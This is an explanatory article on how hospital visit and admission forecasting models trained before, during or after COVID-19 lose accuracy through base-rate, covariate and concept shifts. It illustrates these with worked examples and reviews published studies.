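# Models built during a crisis and used after it ends: lessons from demand and admission forecasting around COVID-19

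## What these models predict and what a regime is

A predictive model estimates an unknown quantity from patterns in past records. Hospitals use such models to plan staff and beds, electricity companies use them to plan generation, and shops use them to order stock. These models rely on the future resembling the records, and during COVID-19 that assumption failed twice. In the spring of 2020, behaviour changed within weeks, and models trained on earlier years became less accurate. Much of that behaviour later changed back, after other models had been trained on pandemic data. The size of a model's errors and what its users can do about them depend partly on which of these two changes it faces.

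### Totals and single patients

A demand forecast predicts a total. *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* (Napoli, Smith-Shain and colleagues, 2023) forecasts monthly visits to four American emergency departments (EDs) that together saw about 250,000 patients a year. Its main method, triple exponential smoothing, uses only past monthly counts and does not represent why people come. The method keeps running estimates of the level, the trend and the seasonal pattern, and three constants set how much weight the newest months get in each.

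Managers use these forecasts to set staffing and budgets. If a forecast is too high, they pay for idle staff, and if it is too low, patients wait. Napoli and colleagues call an error of 5 to 9% unacceptable for financial and logistical planning; 5% would be about 1,000 visits a month across their four departments. England's National Health Service (NHS) has a shorter-range tool that forecasts daily emergency admissions one to three weeks ahead from past totals and factors such as the weather, and shows how accurate recent forecasts were, according to NHS England's *Accident and emergency admissions forecasting tool FDP product privacy notice*. Fifty NHS organisations use it, according to the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*.

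An admission model takes what staff know about a patient in the emergency department (age, means of arrival, main complaint, vital signs) and estimates the probability that the patient will be admitted. Adding up these probabilities for everyone in the department gives the expected number of beds needed. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built for a London teaching hospital. The hospital's bed planners wanted forecasts four times a day, covering the next four and eight hours. The system therefore estimates each patient's chance of admission, then the chance that the admission will happen within the window, and adds an allowance for patients who have yet to arrive. It outputs a probability for each possible number of beds, which shows planners how uncertain the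 total is.

When too few beds are ready, patients wait in the ED or go to the wrong ward, and King and colleagues cite evidence linking this to longer stays and more medical errors. Hospitals also cancel planned admissions to make room. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) proposes a second use for an admission model, as a check on triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. For this use, each patient's probability matters more than the sum, and an error affects one patient.

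### Regimes and structural breaks

A regime is a period in which the process producing the data stays roughly the same. That process includes how people behave, what the rules are, which diseases circulate and how staff record them. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that starts a new regime. A snowstorm that empties the waiting room for a day is too brief to be a break, and winter is not one because the seasonal pattern is part of the regime.

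*Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005) introduces the idea with a series in which each value equals a constant *c*, plus a fraction φ of the previous value, plus noise. Suppose the series is monthly visits in thousands, with *c* = 10 and φ = 0.5. Visits then settle around *c*/(1 − φ) = 20. If *c* drops to 5, they settle around 10. A forecaster can correct the forecasts by substituting the new constant, but the revised model treats the change as a single event that nobody could have foreseen and that will never reverse.

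Hamilton prefers to let *c* depend on a hidden state that switches with some probability. If *p* is the chance that the second state continues for another month, a permanent change means *p* = 1. Hamilton observes that in business cycles and financial crises "the situation, though dramatic, is not permanent", so *p* should be below 1. With *p* = 0.95, the state lasts 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 months on average. "Lasting" therefore means long enough to fill a good part of a training set, and a crisis brings at least two breaks, one when it starts and one when it ends. Hamilton also warns that data seldom contain enough switches to learn what drives them.

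### What can change at a break

A model predicts an outcome *y* from inputs *x*. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(*x*). At the Southampton hospital that Duckworth and colleagues studied, fewer patients walked in during spring 2020, and the average age of patients rose. If an 80-year-old with chest pain was as likely to need a bed as before, only P(*x*) had changed.

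Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(*y*|*x*). For example, in late 2020 the London hospital introduced same-day emergency care, a service meant to avoid unnecessary admissions. A patient whose recorded age, complaint and vital signs would have led to admission in 2019 could now go home the same day.

Base-rate shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(*y*), while the characteristics of cases and of non-cases stay the same. In a bad flu season, a larger share of arrivals may need a bed, even though the records of those who need one resemble those from the year before. By Bayes' rule, this also changes P(*y*|*x*), multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor. If the admission rate falls from 30% to 20%, the overall odds fall from 3:7 to 1:4, a factor of 0.58. A patient's predicted risk of 50% should then become 37%, and a risk of 10% should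 become 6%, but the ranking of patients by risk does not change. Such differences are easy to accommodate, at least in simple linear models, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. Recalibration means adjusting a model's output to current frequencies while keeping most of what the model learned.

Terminology varies between papers. Duckworth and colleagues call covariate shift "data drift". Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, call base-rate shift "label shift". Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, use "concept drift" for any change in the model's performance, whatever its cause. This usage is more confusing because performance can fall while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same, for instance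 when more of the arriving patients are of a type the model never handled well.

Butler and colleagues hold that several of these shifts usually happen together in healthcare, and which label fits can depend on the model's inputs. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites hospital census models during COVID-19 as an example of concept drift, because people with mild illness stayed away and admissions moved towards high-risk patients. That is largely covariate shift for a model that takes severity as an input, but it is concept drift for a model that has only the calendar and past counts, because the same inputs now imply something different. Record-keeping makes the shifts harder to classify. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and Butler and colleagues note that hospitals had recorded earlier cases as pneumonia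 or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

### Ranking patients and counting beds

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases above non-cases. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of case/non-case pairs in which the model gives the case the higher probability. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients given a 10% chance of admission are admitted. An example with ten invented patients shows that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

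| Patient | Probability | Doubled | Admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | yes |
| B | 0.48 | 0.96 | no |
| C | 0.45 | 0.90 | yes |
| D | 0.40 | 0.80 | no |
| E | 0.35 | 0.70 | yes |
| F | 0.30 | 0.60 | no |
| G | 0.20 | 0.40 | no |
| H | 0.15 | 0.30 | no |
| I | 0.10 | 0.20 | no |
| J | 0.07 | 0.14 | no |
| Beds | 3.00 | 6.00 | 3 |

Three admitted and seven discharged patients make 21 pairs with one patient from each group. The admitted patient has the higher predicted probability in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. Doubling every probability keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the predicted number of beds rises from three to six. A model that gives every patient a probability of 0.30 predicts the right number of beds but has an AUROC of 0.5.

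*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a real cancer model, whose AUROC would not change if all its probabilities were divided by 100. Smaller distortions can also change how many people are selected for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart disease risk with nearly equal AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At a 20% risk threshold, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

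### Measuring the error

The common measure for totals is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the average size of the misses, ignoring their sign, with each expressed as a percentage of the actual value. If the forecasts for three months are 8,400, 6,000 and 9,500 visits and the actual numbers are 8,000, 5,000 and 10,000, the errors are 5%, 20% and 5%, and the MAPE is 10%.

Because MAPE divides by the actual value, the same miss counts for more when demand is low. A manager who expects 10,000 visits and gets 4,300 has an error of 133%, while one who expects 4,300 and gets 10,000 has an error of 57%, although both are off by 5,700 visits. In this example, the error is more than twice as large for the old forecast when demand collapses at the start of a crisis as for the opposite mistake when demand returns.

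For admission models, Williams and colleagues report a daily bed error. They add up patients' probabilities of admission to predict each day's total, then average the gap between predicted and actual admissions over a quarter. Suppose a model predicts 52, 48, 55 and 47 admissions on four days and the hospital admits 50, 52, 50 and 50 patients. The gaps are +2, −4, +5 and −3. Their average is zero because the positive and negative gaps cancel, but the average of their absolute values is 3.5 beds.

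Williams and colleagues do not say whether they averaged signed or absolute errors. Their average error on the training data, 0.035 beds, suggests signed errors, because chance alone would put even a perfectly calibrated model more than a bed off on a typical day. King and colleagues used absolute errors so that misses in opposite directions would not cancel. The two groups' bed errors are therefore probably not comparable, though a model that is persistently too high or too low will show up in either.

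### When the pandemic began and ended for hospitals

| When | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late March 2020 | The UK locks down on 23 March; ED visits in London and Southampton drop, and Southampton admits a larger share of those who come |
| April 2020 | NHS emergency attendances are 57% down; COVID-19 gets a diagnosis code |
| April to June 2020 | The London ED is quiet, then visits begin a gradual climb |
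| Late 2020 | Same-day emergency care starts in London |
| Mid-2021 | London visits are back at pre-pandemic levels, but admission has become slower |
| Early 2022 | Western Australia has its first major COVID-19 wave |
| March 2022 | Napoli and colleagues begin their "after" period |

The start of the crisis is easy to date. King and colleagues end their pre-COVID data on 19 March 2020, and moving that date by a few days would make little difference. The end has no such date. In London, the number of visits recovered within about 15 months, but same-day care, which began during the crisis, was still running when the data ended in July 2021. The regime that followed the crisis was therefore different from the one before it.

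A regime depends on place as much as on date. By Napoli and colleagues' dating, the American departments were coming out of the pandemic in the first quarter of 2022. In the same quarter, the hospital near Perth that Williams and colleagues studied was having its first large wave, in a state where 94% of residents had already had a vaccine dose.

### Three ways to combine training and testing

A model's training window is the period of past data used to fit it, and temporal validation tests the model on data from after that window. There are three possible designs, depending on when the training window and the test period fall relative to the crisis, and a result from one design does not show what another would find.

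Some models were trained on data from before the crisis and then tested during it. Duckworth and colleagues trained theirs on attendances from 2019 and tested it up to 30 April 2020, which covers only the first weeks of the pandemic. Williams and colleagues trained their base model on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Both models are static, meaning they were trained once and never updated. These tests measure how well a model trained in normal times works in an emergency, but they do not cover models trained during the emergency and used in normal times.

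A crisis-trained model is one whose data come wholly or mainly from the crisis period. The question is how well it predicts if its users keep it afterwards. The London tool in live use when King and colleagues published in July 2022 was trained on data starting in November 2020. But its published tests end in July 2021, so they test a crisis-trained model late in the crisis rather than after it.

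Other models were fitted to data from both periods, usually through retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer or additional data. Williams and colleagues retrained one version every quarter and another every half-year, each time adding the new months to all the data since 2016. By 2023 the training data covered the years before the pandemic and most of the pandemic itself. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tests the same approach at weekly to monthly intervals over five years that include COVID-19.

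A forecast with a moving window changes from one design to another without anyone deciding to change it. For some of their methods, Napoli and colleagues used data from the preceding 24 months. For April 2020, almost all of those months were normal. For March 2022, the first month of their "after" period, the window ran from March 2020 to February 2022, so it covered only pandemic months.

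## How crisis data cause errors after the crisis

A model fitted only to pandemic months has an average rate, a seasonal pattern and input weights that reflect pandemic conditions. Nothing in the model marks these values as temporary, so it goes on applying them when conditions change. Errors can then arise in four ways: the base rate can be out of date, the level and seasonal terms of a time series can carry the shock forward, the inputs can stop meaning what they did during the pandemic, and so can the recorded outcome.

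### The base rate in the intercept

Many models of hospital admission are logistic regressions. For each patient, such a model calculates

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of admission, the *x*s are inputs such as age, and the *b*s are their weights. The intercept *a* is the same for every patient. Ordinary fitting sets it so that the predicted probabilities add up to the number of admissions in the training data. The intercept therefore absorbs whatever all the training patients had in common, such as the absence of a vaccine. (Models built from decision trees have no intercept, but they store the same information in the admission rates of their final groups.)

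In *PandemicPrediction*, Fridgeirsson and Reps tested older models, trained on influenza patients, on insured Americans with a COVID-19 diagnosis or a positive test. The hospitalisation rate among these patients fell from 7.7% in the last quarter of 2020 to 1.8% in the second quarter of 2022. A hypothetical model calibrated to the late-2020 patients would predict 77 admissions among 1,000 patients with similar characteristics in spring 2022, when 18 would occur. A hospital that planned beds from this model would prepare more than four times as many as it needed.

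If this had been a pure base-rate shift, every patient's odds would have fallen to 0.22 times their earlier value, and the model's intercept would be too high by 1.5. Lowering the intercept by that amount would fix the model, though the error would not show up in the AUROC.

In reality, the change in risk differed between patients. Vaccination in the United States began only in the last weeks of 2020, so a model trained on the last quarter of that year has no useful input for vaccination and gives a vaccinated and an unvaccinated 70-year-old the same risk. Lowering the intercept corrects the average prediction for the two, but leaves it too high for the vaccinated patient and too low for the unvaccinated one. The figure of 77 also assumes that the mix of patients stayed the same. If the patients of 2022 were younger and the model uses age, it would predict fewer than 77, though still too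 many for each age group.

### Level and seasonal terms that absorb the shock

Napoli and colleagues applied triple exponential smoothing, also called the Holt-Winters method, to emergency departments. NIST's *Triple Exponential Smoothing* gives the equations, in which *y*(*t*) is the count in month *t* and *L* is the length of the seasonal cycle, here 12 months.

| Quantity | Equation |
| --- | --- |
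| Level | S(t) = α · y(t)/I(t − L) + (1 − α) · [S(t − 1) + b(t − 1)] |
| Trend | b(t) = γ · [S(t) − S(t − 1)] + (1 − γ) · b(t − 1) |
| Seasonal index | I(t) = β · y(t)/S(t) + (1 − β) · I(t − L) |
| Forecast *m* months ahead | F(t + m) = [S(t) + m · b(t)] · I(t − L + m) |

An index of 1.2 for January means that January is usually 20% above the level. The three weights, α, β and γ, lie between 0 and 1. (Napoli and colleagues use β for the trend and γ for the seasonal index.)

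Suppose a department normally has 100 visits a month, with no trend or seasonal pattern, so every seasonal index is 1. In April, during a lockdown, it has 60 visits. In May, visits return to 100 and stay there. The trend is fixed at zero, and each weight in use is 0.5.

| Forecast for | Only the level updates | Only the index updates | Both update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | 80 | 100 | 80 |
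| June | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Next April | 100 | 80 | 88 |
| Next May | 100 | 100 | 113 |

If only the level updates, it falls to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 80, which becomes the forecast for May. The error then halves every month. If only the seasonal index updates, the level stays at 100 and the forecast for May is correct. But the April index falls to 0.5 × 60/100 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, so the forecast for the following April is 80. This error doesn't appear until then, and it halves only once a year because the April index updates only in April.

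In practice, both estimates usually update. The forecast for the second April is then 88. When the actual number is 100, the method treats part of the difference as growth and raises the level to 107. The index for May is also too high, at 1.06, because visits in the first May were well above the depressed level. The forecast for the second May is therefore 113, even though there were exactly 100 visits in each of the previous twelve months.

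A trend term can cause larger errors over long horizons. If the trend also updates with a weight of 0.5, the April lockdown figure changes it from zero to −10 visits a month. The forecast made in April then drops to 70 visits for May and 20 for October.

Crisis data can also distort the smoothing weights and starting values. Software normally chooses the weights that would have best forecast past data. Goodwin (2010) points out in *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing* that unusual months distort this choice, and later forecasts may react too slowly or too quickly to real changes. For the starting values, NIST advises using two complete seasons. If those are 24 pandemic months, both Aprils come from the crisis.

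Economists have seen this delayed error before in official statistics. Agencies remove normal seasonal swings from economic data, estimating a normal January from a weighted average of recent Januaries. Wright (2013), in *Unseasonal Seasonals?*, argued that these procedures had treated the 2007–09 downturn as a change in seasonality. The worst months came in early 2009, so the procedures lowered the norm for that time of year. For the next few years, growth seemed to be strong in spring and then fade, a pattern that Liberty Street Economics' *Reasonable Seasonals?* (2021) calls a seasonal echo.

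In 2020 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics anticipated the problem and set its software to ignore the most disrupted figures. In April of that year, it did this for sectors that made up about 90% of employment. Liberty Street Economics measured the remaining distortion by repeating the seasonal adjustment while ignoring every sector's figures from March 2020 onward. The comparison implied that official figures would overstate job growth by about 90,000 a month in March and April 2021. This error was small compared with the swings in employment at the time, but only because the agency had intervened. Many hospital forecasts run in a spreadsheet or a scheduling system, with no statistician to mark the outliers.

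Two urgent-care clinics in Auckland forecast each day's visits as the previous year's number plus 5%. *Forecasting Patient Flows with Pandemic Induced Concept Drift using Explainable Machine Learning* (Susnjak and Maddigan, 2022) uses this rule as its benchmark. The rule carries any rise or fall in visits during 2020 into the forecasts for 2021.

| MAPE of the clinics' rule | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 (to mid-year) |
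| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger clinic | 11.7% | 29.9% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Smaller clinic | 17.0% | 28.2% | 29.9% | 20.2% |

In 2020 the rule used normal counts to forecast a pandemic year, and from 2021 it relied on pandemic counts. At the smaller clinic, its forecasts were slightly less accurate in 2021 than in 2020. New lockdowns also caused errors in 2021, so these figures do not show how much of the error came from relying on pandemic counts. Napoli and colleagues found that forecasts for the American departments stayed less accurate after the pandemic than before it, but that finding has the same limitation.

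### Inputs that stop being informative

Susnjak and Maddigan also built machine-learning forecasts, which they refitted every week on up to five years of data and tested on data from 2017 to mid-2022. The inputs included past visits, Google searches for symptoms, pedestrian counts, and New Zealand's COVID-19 alert level, which ranged from 1 to 4. By 2021 the alert level was among the most influential inputs, and it outweighed all the others on two pandemic dates that they examined closely.

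Such outside indicators are most useful when past data predict poorly. At the larger clinic, removing past visits from the inputs raised the best model's error from 7.5% to 9.7% in 2019, but only from 11.6% to 12.4% in 2020. A model trained mainly on crisis data will therefore tend to rely heavily on inputs whose usefulness depends on the crisis continuing.

New Zealand later replaced its alert levels with a traffic light system. To keep using the alert level as an input, the researchers coded green as 1 and both orange and red as 2. The input could no longer take the values 3 and 4, where most of the measured effect lay, and a 2 now stood for a different set of rules. When restrictions end altogether, such an input becomes constant. Suppose a model has learned that daily visits equal 110 − 10 × alert level. If the level stays at 1, the model forecasts 100 visits every day. If the scale is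 abolished and the software replaces the missing value with zero, the forecast rises to 110, which is higher than for any real alert level.

An input can also keep varying while its relation to the outcome changes. Nouvellet, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission*, compared phone-based measures of movement with the spread of the virus in 52 countries up to October 2020. In 42 of them, the relation changed during the year, typically as governments relaxed strict controls. In those countries, movement explained a median of 74% of the variation in transmission before the change and 30% after it. In the UK, movement at first had to fall by 43% for the epidemic to shrink. Later a fall of 18% was enough, probably because people who went out were keeping their distance in other ways. A model fitted to the first period would have forecast growth at a 30%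 reduction in movement, when the later relation implied decline.

Even a single lockdown's effect on mobility weakened over time. *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month* (Joshi and Musalem, 2021) found this decline in data from countries around the world. A yes-or-no input for "lockdown" averages over the strict first weeks and the looser later ones.

The share of tests that come back positive depends on who gets tested. If 1,000 people in a town take a free test in a week and 50 are positive, the positivity rate is 5%. After the free programme closes, only 100 people, all with symptoms, take a test, and 20 are positive. The rate is now 20%, although the number of infections may not have changed. A model that learned to forecast admissions from the positivity rate in the first period would forecast a surge.

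Some inputs stopped being updated. Apple ended its mobility reports on 14 April 2022 (Finazzi, 2022, *Replacing discontinued Big Tech mobility reports*), and Google has not updated its reports since 15 October 2022 (Google, *See how your community moved differently due to COVID-19*). By then the Google figures were already hard to interpret. They compared each day with the same weekday in a five-week baseline from 3 January to 6 February 2020. Google's *Mobility Report CSV Documentation* warns that a given value might not indicate the same behaviour as it did in April 2020, because people had moved house and Google had updated its information about shops.

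Finazzi looked for a replacement for Google's mobility data using the movements of 3.8 million smartphones. The smartphone measures correlated well with Google's in countries where the data covered at least one person in every 1,000 to 10,000. But they track kilometres travelled and the share of people who stayed put, while Google's track visits relative to the baseline, so a forecaster can't substitute one for the other without refitting the model. A system that fills the gap by repeating the last published value is more dangerous, because it keeps producing forecasts without an error message.

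### Outcomes that change

Hospital staff decide whom to admit, so a model of admissions partly learns hospital policy. Suppose doctors score severity from 1 to 10 and normally admit patients who score 7 or more, but during a bed shortage they admit only those who score 9 or more. A model trained during the shortage gives patients who score 7 or 8 almost no chance of admission. When beds are free again, doctors admit these patients and the model misses all of them. Its predictions for everyone else are still correct, so raising every patient's probability by the same factor would improve some predictions but make others worse. A model trained before a new pathway opened, such as the London hospital's same-day emergency care, makes the opposite error and predicts too many admissions.

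Testing rules change the outcome rate by changing who counts as a patient. In the American data, the hospitalisation rate fell from 28.0% in the first quarter of 2020 to 9.9% in the second, while the number of recorded cases rose from about 5,000 to about 118,000. Fridgeirsson and Reps included anyone with a diagnosis or a positive test, and early in 2020 tests were scarce and went largely to people who were already very ill. If wider testing had added 183 mild cases for every 100 known ones, with no extra admissions, the rate would have fallen from 28.0% to 9.9% without any change in the disease. The counts alone are not enough to determine how much of the fall was due to wider testing. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the first-quarter patients would greatly overestimate the risk for those in the second quarter.

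Visit counts have a similar weakness, because they record how many patients a clinic saw, which can differ from how many wanted care. The smaller Auckland clinic closed partially for some of the pandemic, and a model fitted to those days as ordinary data would underestimate demand. General practitioners also closed during lockdowns, which could send their patients to urgent care. When restrictions loosened, Susnjak and Maddigan saw extra visits that they attribute to pent-up demand, so the weeks after a lockdown are also a poor guide to normal demand.

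### Lucas on changes of policy

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to expect such failures. He criticised the use of forecasting models to compare economic policies. The relations in these models summarise people's decisions, which depend on what they expect, and their expectations depend on the policy in force. A change of policy will therefore change the relations, even those that fitted past data very well.

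His best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and output. In a simplified version with invented numbers, output rises above its trend by half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds what people expect. If inflation has averaged 2% for years, people expect 2%, and the data follow the equation

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

A year of 4% inflation brings a gap of +1 while people still expect 2%. Once they expect 4%, the gap returns to zero, but the equation still predicts +1, which could lead an economist to conclude wrongly that permanent 4% inflation would keep output high. The error comes from the equation's intercept of −1, which is minus half of the 2% inflation people used to expect. The intercept of an admission model trained in 2020 similarly reflects the absence of a vaccine.

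Lucas's argument applies wherever a relation depends on choices that people make in response to rules or expectations. People with chest pain decide whether to go to hospital during a lockdown, for example, and doctors decide whether to keep a bed free for a sicker patient. An alert-level effect estimated in 2020 may therefore poorly predict the effect of a new lockdown years later, when people would judge the danger differently. The argument doesn't explain failures caused by the virus becoming milder or by a new diagnosis code, which can break a model even if everyone makes the same choices as before.

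Lucas wrote that his conclusion is "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, because the relations usually drift slowly and forecasters already shift their intercepts when recent errors all go in one direction. Refitting a model every week gives its forecasts for the next week some of this protection against drift. Static models and forecasts of what would happen under rules not yet in force don't have it. Lucas also warned that some policies, such as a temporary tax surcharge, cause an immediate jump, and the jump caused by a lockdown is much larger.

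### Why the end is harder to model than the start

In the countries that Nouvellet and colleagues studied, median mobility fell to 63% below baseline within weeks. The recovery was slow and uneven, and in late October 2020 mobility was still 14% below baseline. Finazzi found that movement in Italy, Greece and Turkey recovered quickly in the summer of 2020 and fell again the following winter, while it recovered slowly in most of the other 14 countries. Americans' average daily travel was still changing markedly between 2021 and 2022.

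A slow change produces errors that look like noise. When monthly visits drop suddenly from 100 to 60, the first forecast is 40 too high, which is an obvious error. Suppose visits then recover to 90 over a year, rising by 2.5 a month, and the forecaster uses a level weight of 0.5 and no trend. The forecasts soon settle at about 5 visits too low and stay there until the recovery ends. Chance typically moves monthly counts of this size by 8 or 9, so no single month looks wrong. A trend term would remove the lag, but the forecasts would overshoot when the recovery stopped, and nobody knows beforehand where it will stop.

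A lockdown starts on a known date, so a forecaster can give it its own variable. The lifting of restrictions is harder to model because it often happens piecemeal, with exceptions and reversals. Lucas argued that when a policy changes through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people learn about it only gradually, and past data cannot predict their response. He saw more hope of predicting the response to fully announced changes in rules.

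Some changes, such as the London hospital's same-day care, outlast the crisis, so a forecaster has to learn a new pattern instead of going back to the old one. A change in level can show up within a month or two, but a new seasonal pattern takes at least a year to observe once, and longer to distinguish from an unusual year.

The American hospitalisation rate didn't settle after spring 2022 either. It rose from 1.8% that spring to 2.2% in the summer, 3.1% in the autumn and 3.2% in the first quarter of 2023. Less testing of mild cases may explain part of the increase but cannot explain all of it, because hospitalisations rose by a quarter while recorded cases fell by 29%. A model adjusted to the 1.8% rate would have predicted 18 admissions per 1,000 recorded cases in early 2023, when there were 32.

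## Forecasts of total demand before, during and after COVID

Napoli and colleagues compared forecasts with actual monthly visits at their four American emergency departments from March 2018 to April 2023. They used four versions of exponential smoothing, each using data from the preceding 12 or 24 months. Averaged over methods and departments, the mean absolute percentage error was 3.88% in the 23 months before the pandemic, 15.21% in the 25 months they counted as the pandemic, and 6.45% in the 14 months after it. The forecasts regained most of their lost accuracy, but the errors were still two-thirds larger than before the pandemic.

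| MAPE | Before | During | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three adult departments | 3.03% | 11.89% | 4.48% |
| Children's department | 6.42% | 25.18% | 12.34% |
| All four | 3.88% | 15.21% | 6.45% |

The children's department accounts for more than half of the rise in the overall average between the first period and the last. Low visit numbers don't explain this, because the department had nearly 55,000 visits a year before the pandemic, while the smallest adult department had about 33,000. Napoli and colleagues give no reason, but one likely cause is that children's visits depend more on respiratory infections, which lockdowns suppressed and which later returned outside their usual seasons.

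The researchers treat an error of up to 5.8% as acceptable (the pre-pandemic average plus one standard deviation). Forecasts for the adult departments met that standard in 49% of months during the pandemic and 71% after it. Forecasts for the children's department met it in only 17% of months during the pandemic and 23% after it.

The pre-pandemic errors may be somewhat too low. Three of the four methods need 24 months of earlier data, but the "before" period lasts only 23 months, and Napoli and colleagues describe no data from before March 2018. They may have used older counts without saying so. Otherwise, the "before" errors partly reflect how well the methods fit months they had already seen, and some of the gap between 3.88% and 6.45% is an artefact.

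### Why the errors stayed higher

The remaining error has two obvious explanations. Demand may have settled into a regular pattern while the training window still contained pandemic months, in which case the forecasts will recover on their own once those months drop out. Or demand itself may have become less predictable, and then a training window without pandemic months would not help much.

Comparing the 12-month and 24-month versions of the Holt-Winters method gives a rough test of whether pandemic months in the data window were the whole problem in the "after" period. Those months made up on average 46% of the shorter window and 73% of the longer one, so the longer window should have done worse if they were, but it did slightly better. For the adult departments, the 12-month version had the lower error before the pandemic (2.36% against 2.59%), the two were equal during it (8.9%), and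 the 24-month version had the lower error afterwards (3.98% against 4.11%).

This is only weak evidence against the first explanation. A difference of 0.13 points over 14 months could easily be chance. The longer window also includes each calendar month twice, which helps estimate a seasonal pattern, and that may have outweighed the harm from the extra pandemic months.

A comparison between methods with and without a seasonal term is more informative.

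| Adult departments, MAPE | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No seasonal term | 5.01% | 5.57% |
| Excel's seasonal method | 2.18% | 4.26% |
| Holt-Winters, 12 months | 2.36% | 4.11% |
| Holt-Winters, 24 months | 2.59% | 3.98% |

The method without a seasonal term was barely less accurate after the pandemic than before it. The seasonal methods lost much more accuracy, and their advantage over the non-seasonal method fell from about 2.6 points to about 1.5. If visits had simply become noisier from month to month, all four methods should have become clearly less accurate. The added error therefore seems to come mostly from the seasonal pattern. Both explanations remain possible, because the methods may have learned a false seasonal pattern from 2020 and 2021, or visits may no longer have followed a stable one.

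Napoli and colleagues lean towards the second view. They doubted that the forecasts would improve much in the short term, because COVID-19 surges had not followed a predictable pattern. Their design can't show which view is right. A 12-month window is free of pandemic months only from March 2023, which leaves two months to test, and a 24-month window is free of them only from March 2024, after the study's data end. They could also have rerun the forecasts with the pandemic months removed or replaced, but they report no such comparison.

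### What later studies add

Some later researchers left the pandemic months out of training. In *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visits to a hospital in Palma from December 2015 to February 2018. The model used the calendar, the weather and the numbers of residents and tourists, but no recent visit counts. The researchers discarded data from March 2020 to December 2021 and tested the model on 2022 without retraining it. Its errors were considerably larger than before the pandemic, and they concluded that hospitals should retrain such models as soon as they have enough post-COVID data.

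The model's age might explain this failure. Pandemic data cannot, because the training data included no pandemic months. By the end of 2022 the training data were nearly five years old, and visits had been growing steadily before the pandemic. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and cannot predict a value higher than those in its training data. It would probably have underestimated visits in Palma even without COVID-19.

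Leaving out the crisis years also lengthens the gap between the training data and the period being forecast. *Time-series-based forecasting of accident-related referrals to Maharaj Nakorn Chiang Mai Hospital* tested forecasts for a Thai hospital on 2023 and 2024. A version trained without 2019 to 2022 had a MAPE of 97.7%, while one that kept those years and dropped 2007 to 2010 had 63.4%. The first version lost 2019, a normal year, along with the pandemic years, so its data ended in 2018. A version that dropped years from both ends of the record had a MAPE of 60.9%, so the results do not point to a simple rule about which years to drop. The errors were too large for any of these forecasts to be much use to a planner.

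The model in *Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden* was built after the crisis. It forecasts weekly hospital admissions in Taiwan for enterovirus, a common childhood infection, one week ahead. The researchers trained it on data from 2023 to early October 2024 and tested it on the last 12 weeks of 2024. Its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 6.08% on the training data and 17.27% in the test. Admissions averaged 92 a week in the training period and 127 in the test period. The researchers attribute this gap to an epidemic pattern that was still changing after restrictions ended.

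That would support the view that demand had become harder to predict. But random forests, which they also used here, almost always fit their training data much better than new data. Without a comparable test from before 2020, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the pandemic's aftermath. The result does show that training on data without lockdown months doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

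Data from Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting*, could come closer to an answer. The researchers forecast daily visits to a Florida emergency department a week ahead, using records from March 2017 to December 2025, and deliberately kept the pandemic in. Each forecast used the preceding 365 days, so forecasts for the last years of the series used only post-pandemic data. A seasonal statistical method and XGBoost, a machine-learning method, tied with a MAPE of 13.82%, while a neural network had 17.27%.

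However, Huang and colleagues report these errors only for the whole period, not separately for before, during and after COVID. Their median error was about 8 patients a day and their mean error was 9.6, which suggests that some periods of unusually large errors raised the mean, and spring 2020 is an obvious candidate.

Their error of 13.82% is not evidence that forecasting has become harder since Napoli and colleagues reported 3.88%. The Florida department has about 85 visits a day. If patients arrive independently, a forecaster who knew the true average for each day would still miss by about 7 patients, or 9%. For monthly totals in the thousands, chance alone would cause an error of only 1 or 2%.

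Other recent work avoids the comparison by design. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting* (2026) uses data only from 1 August 2021 onwards, because earlier demand was atypical. *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models* covers two San Diego emergency departments from October 2022 to October 2024 and forecasts boarding, the number of admitted patients still waiting there for a bed.

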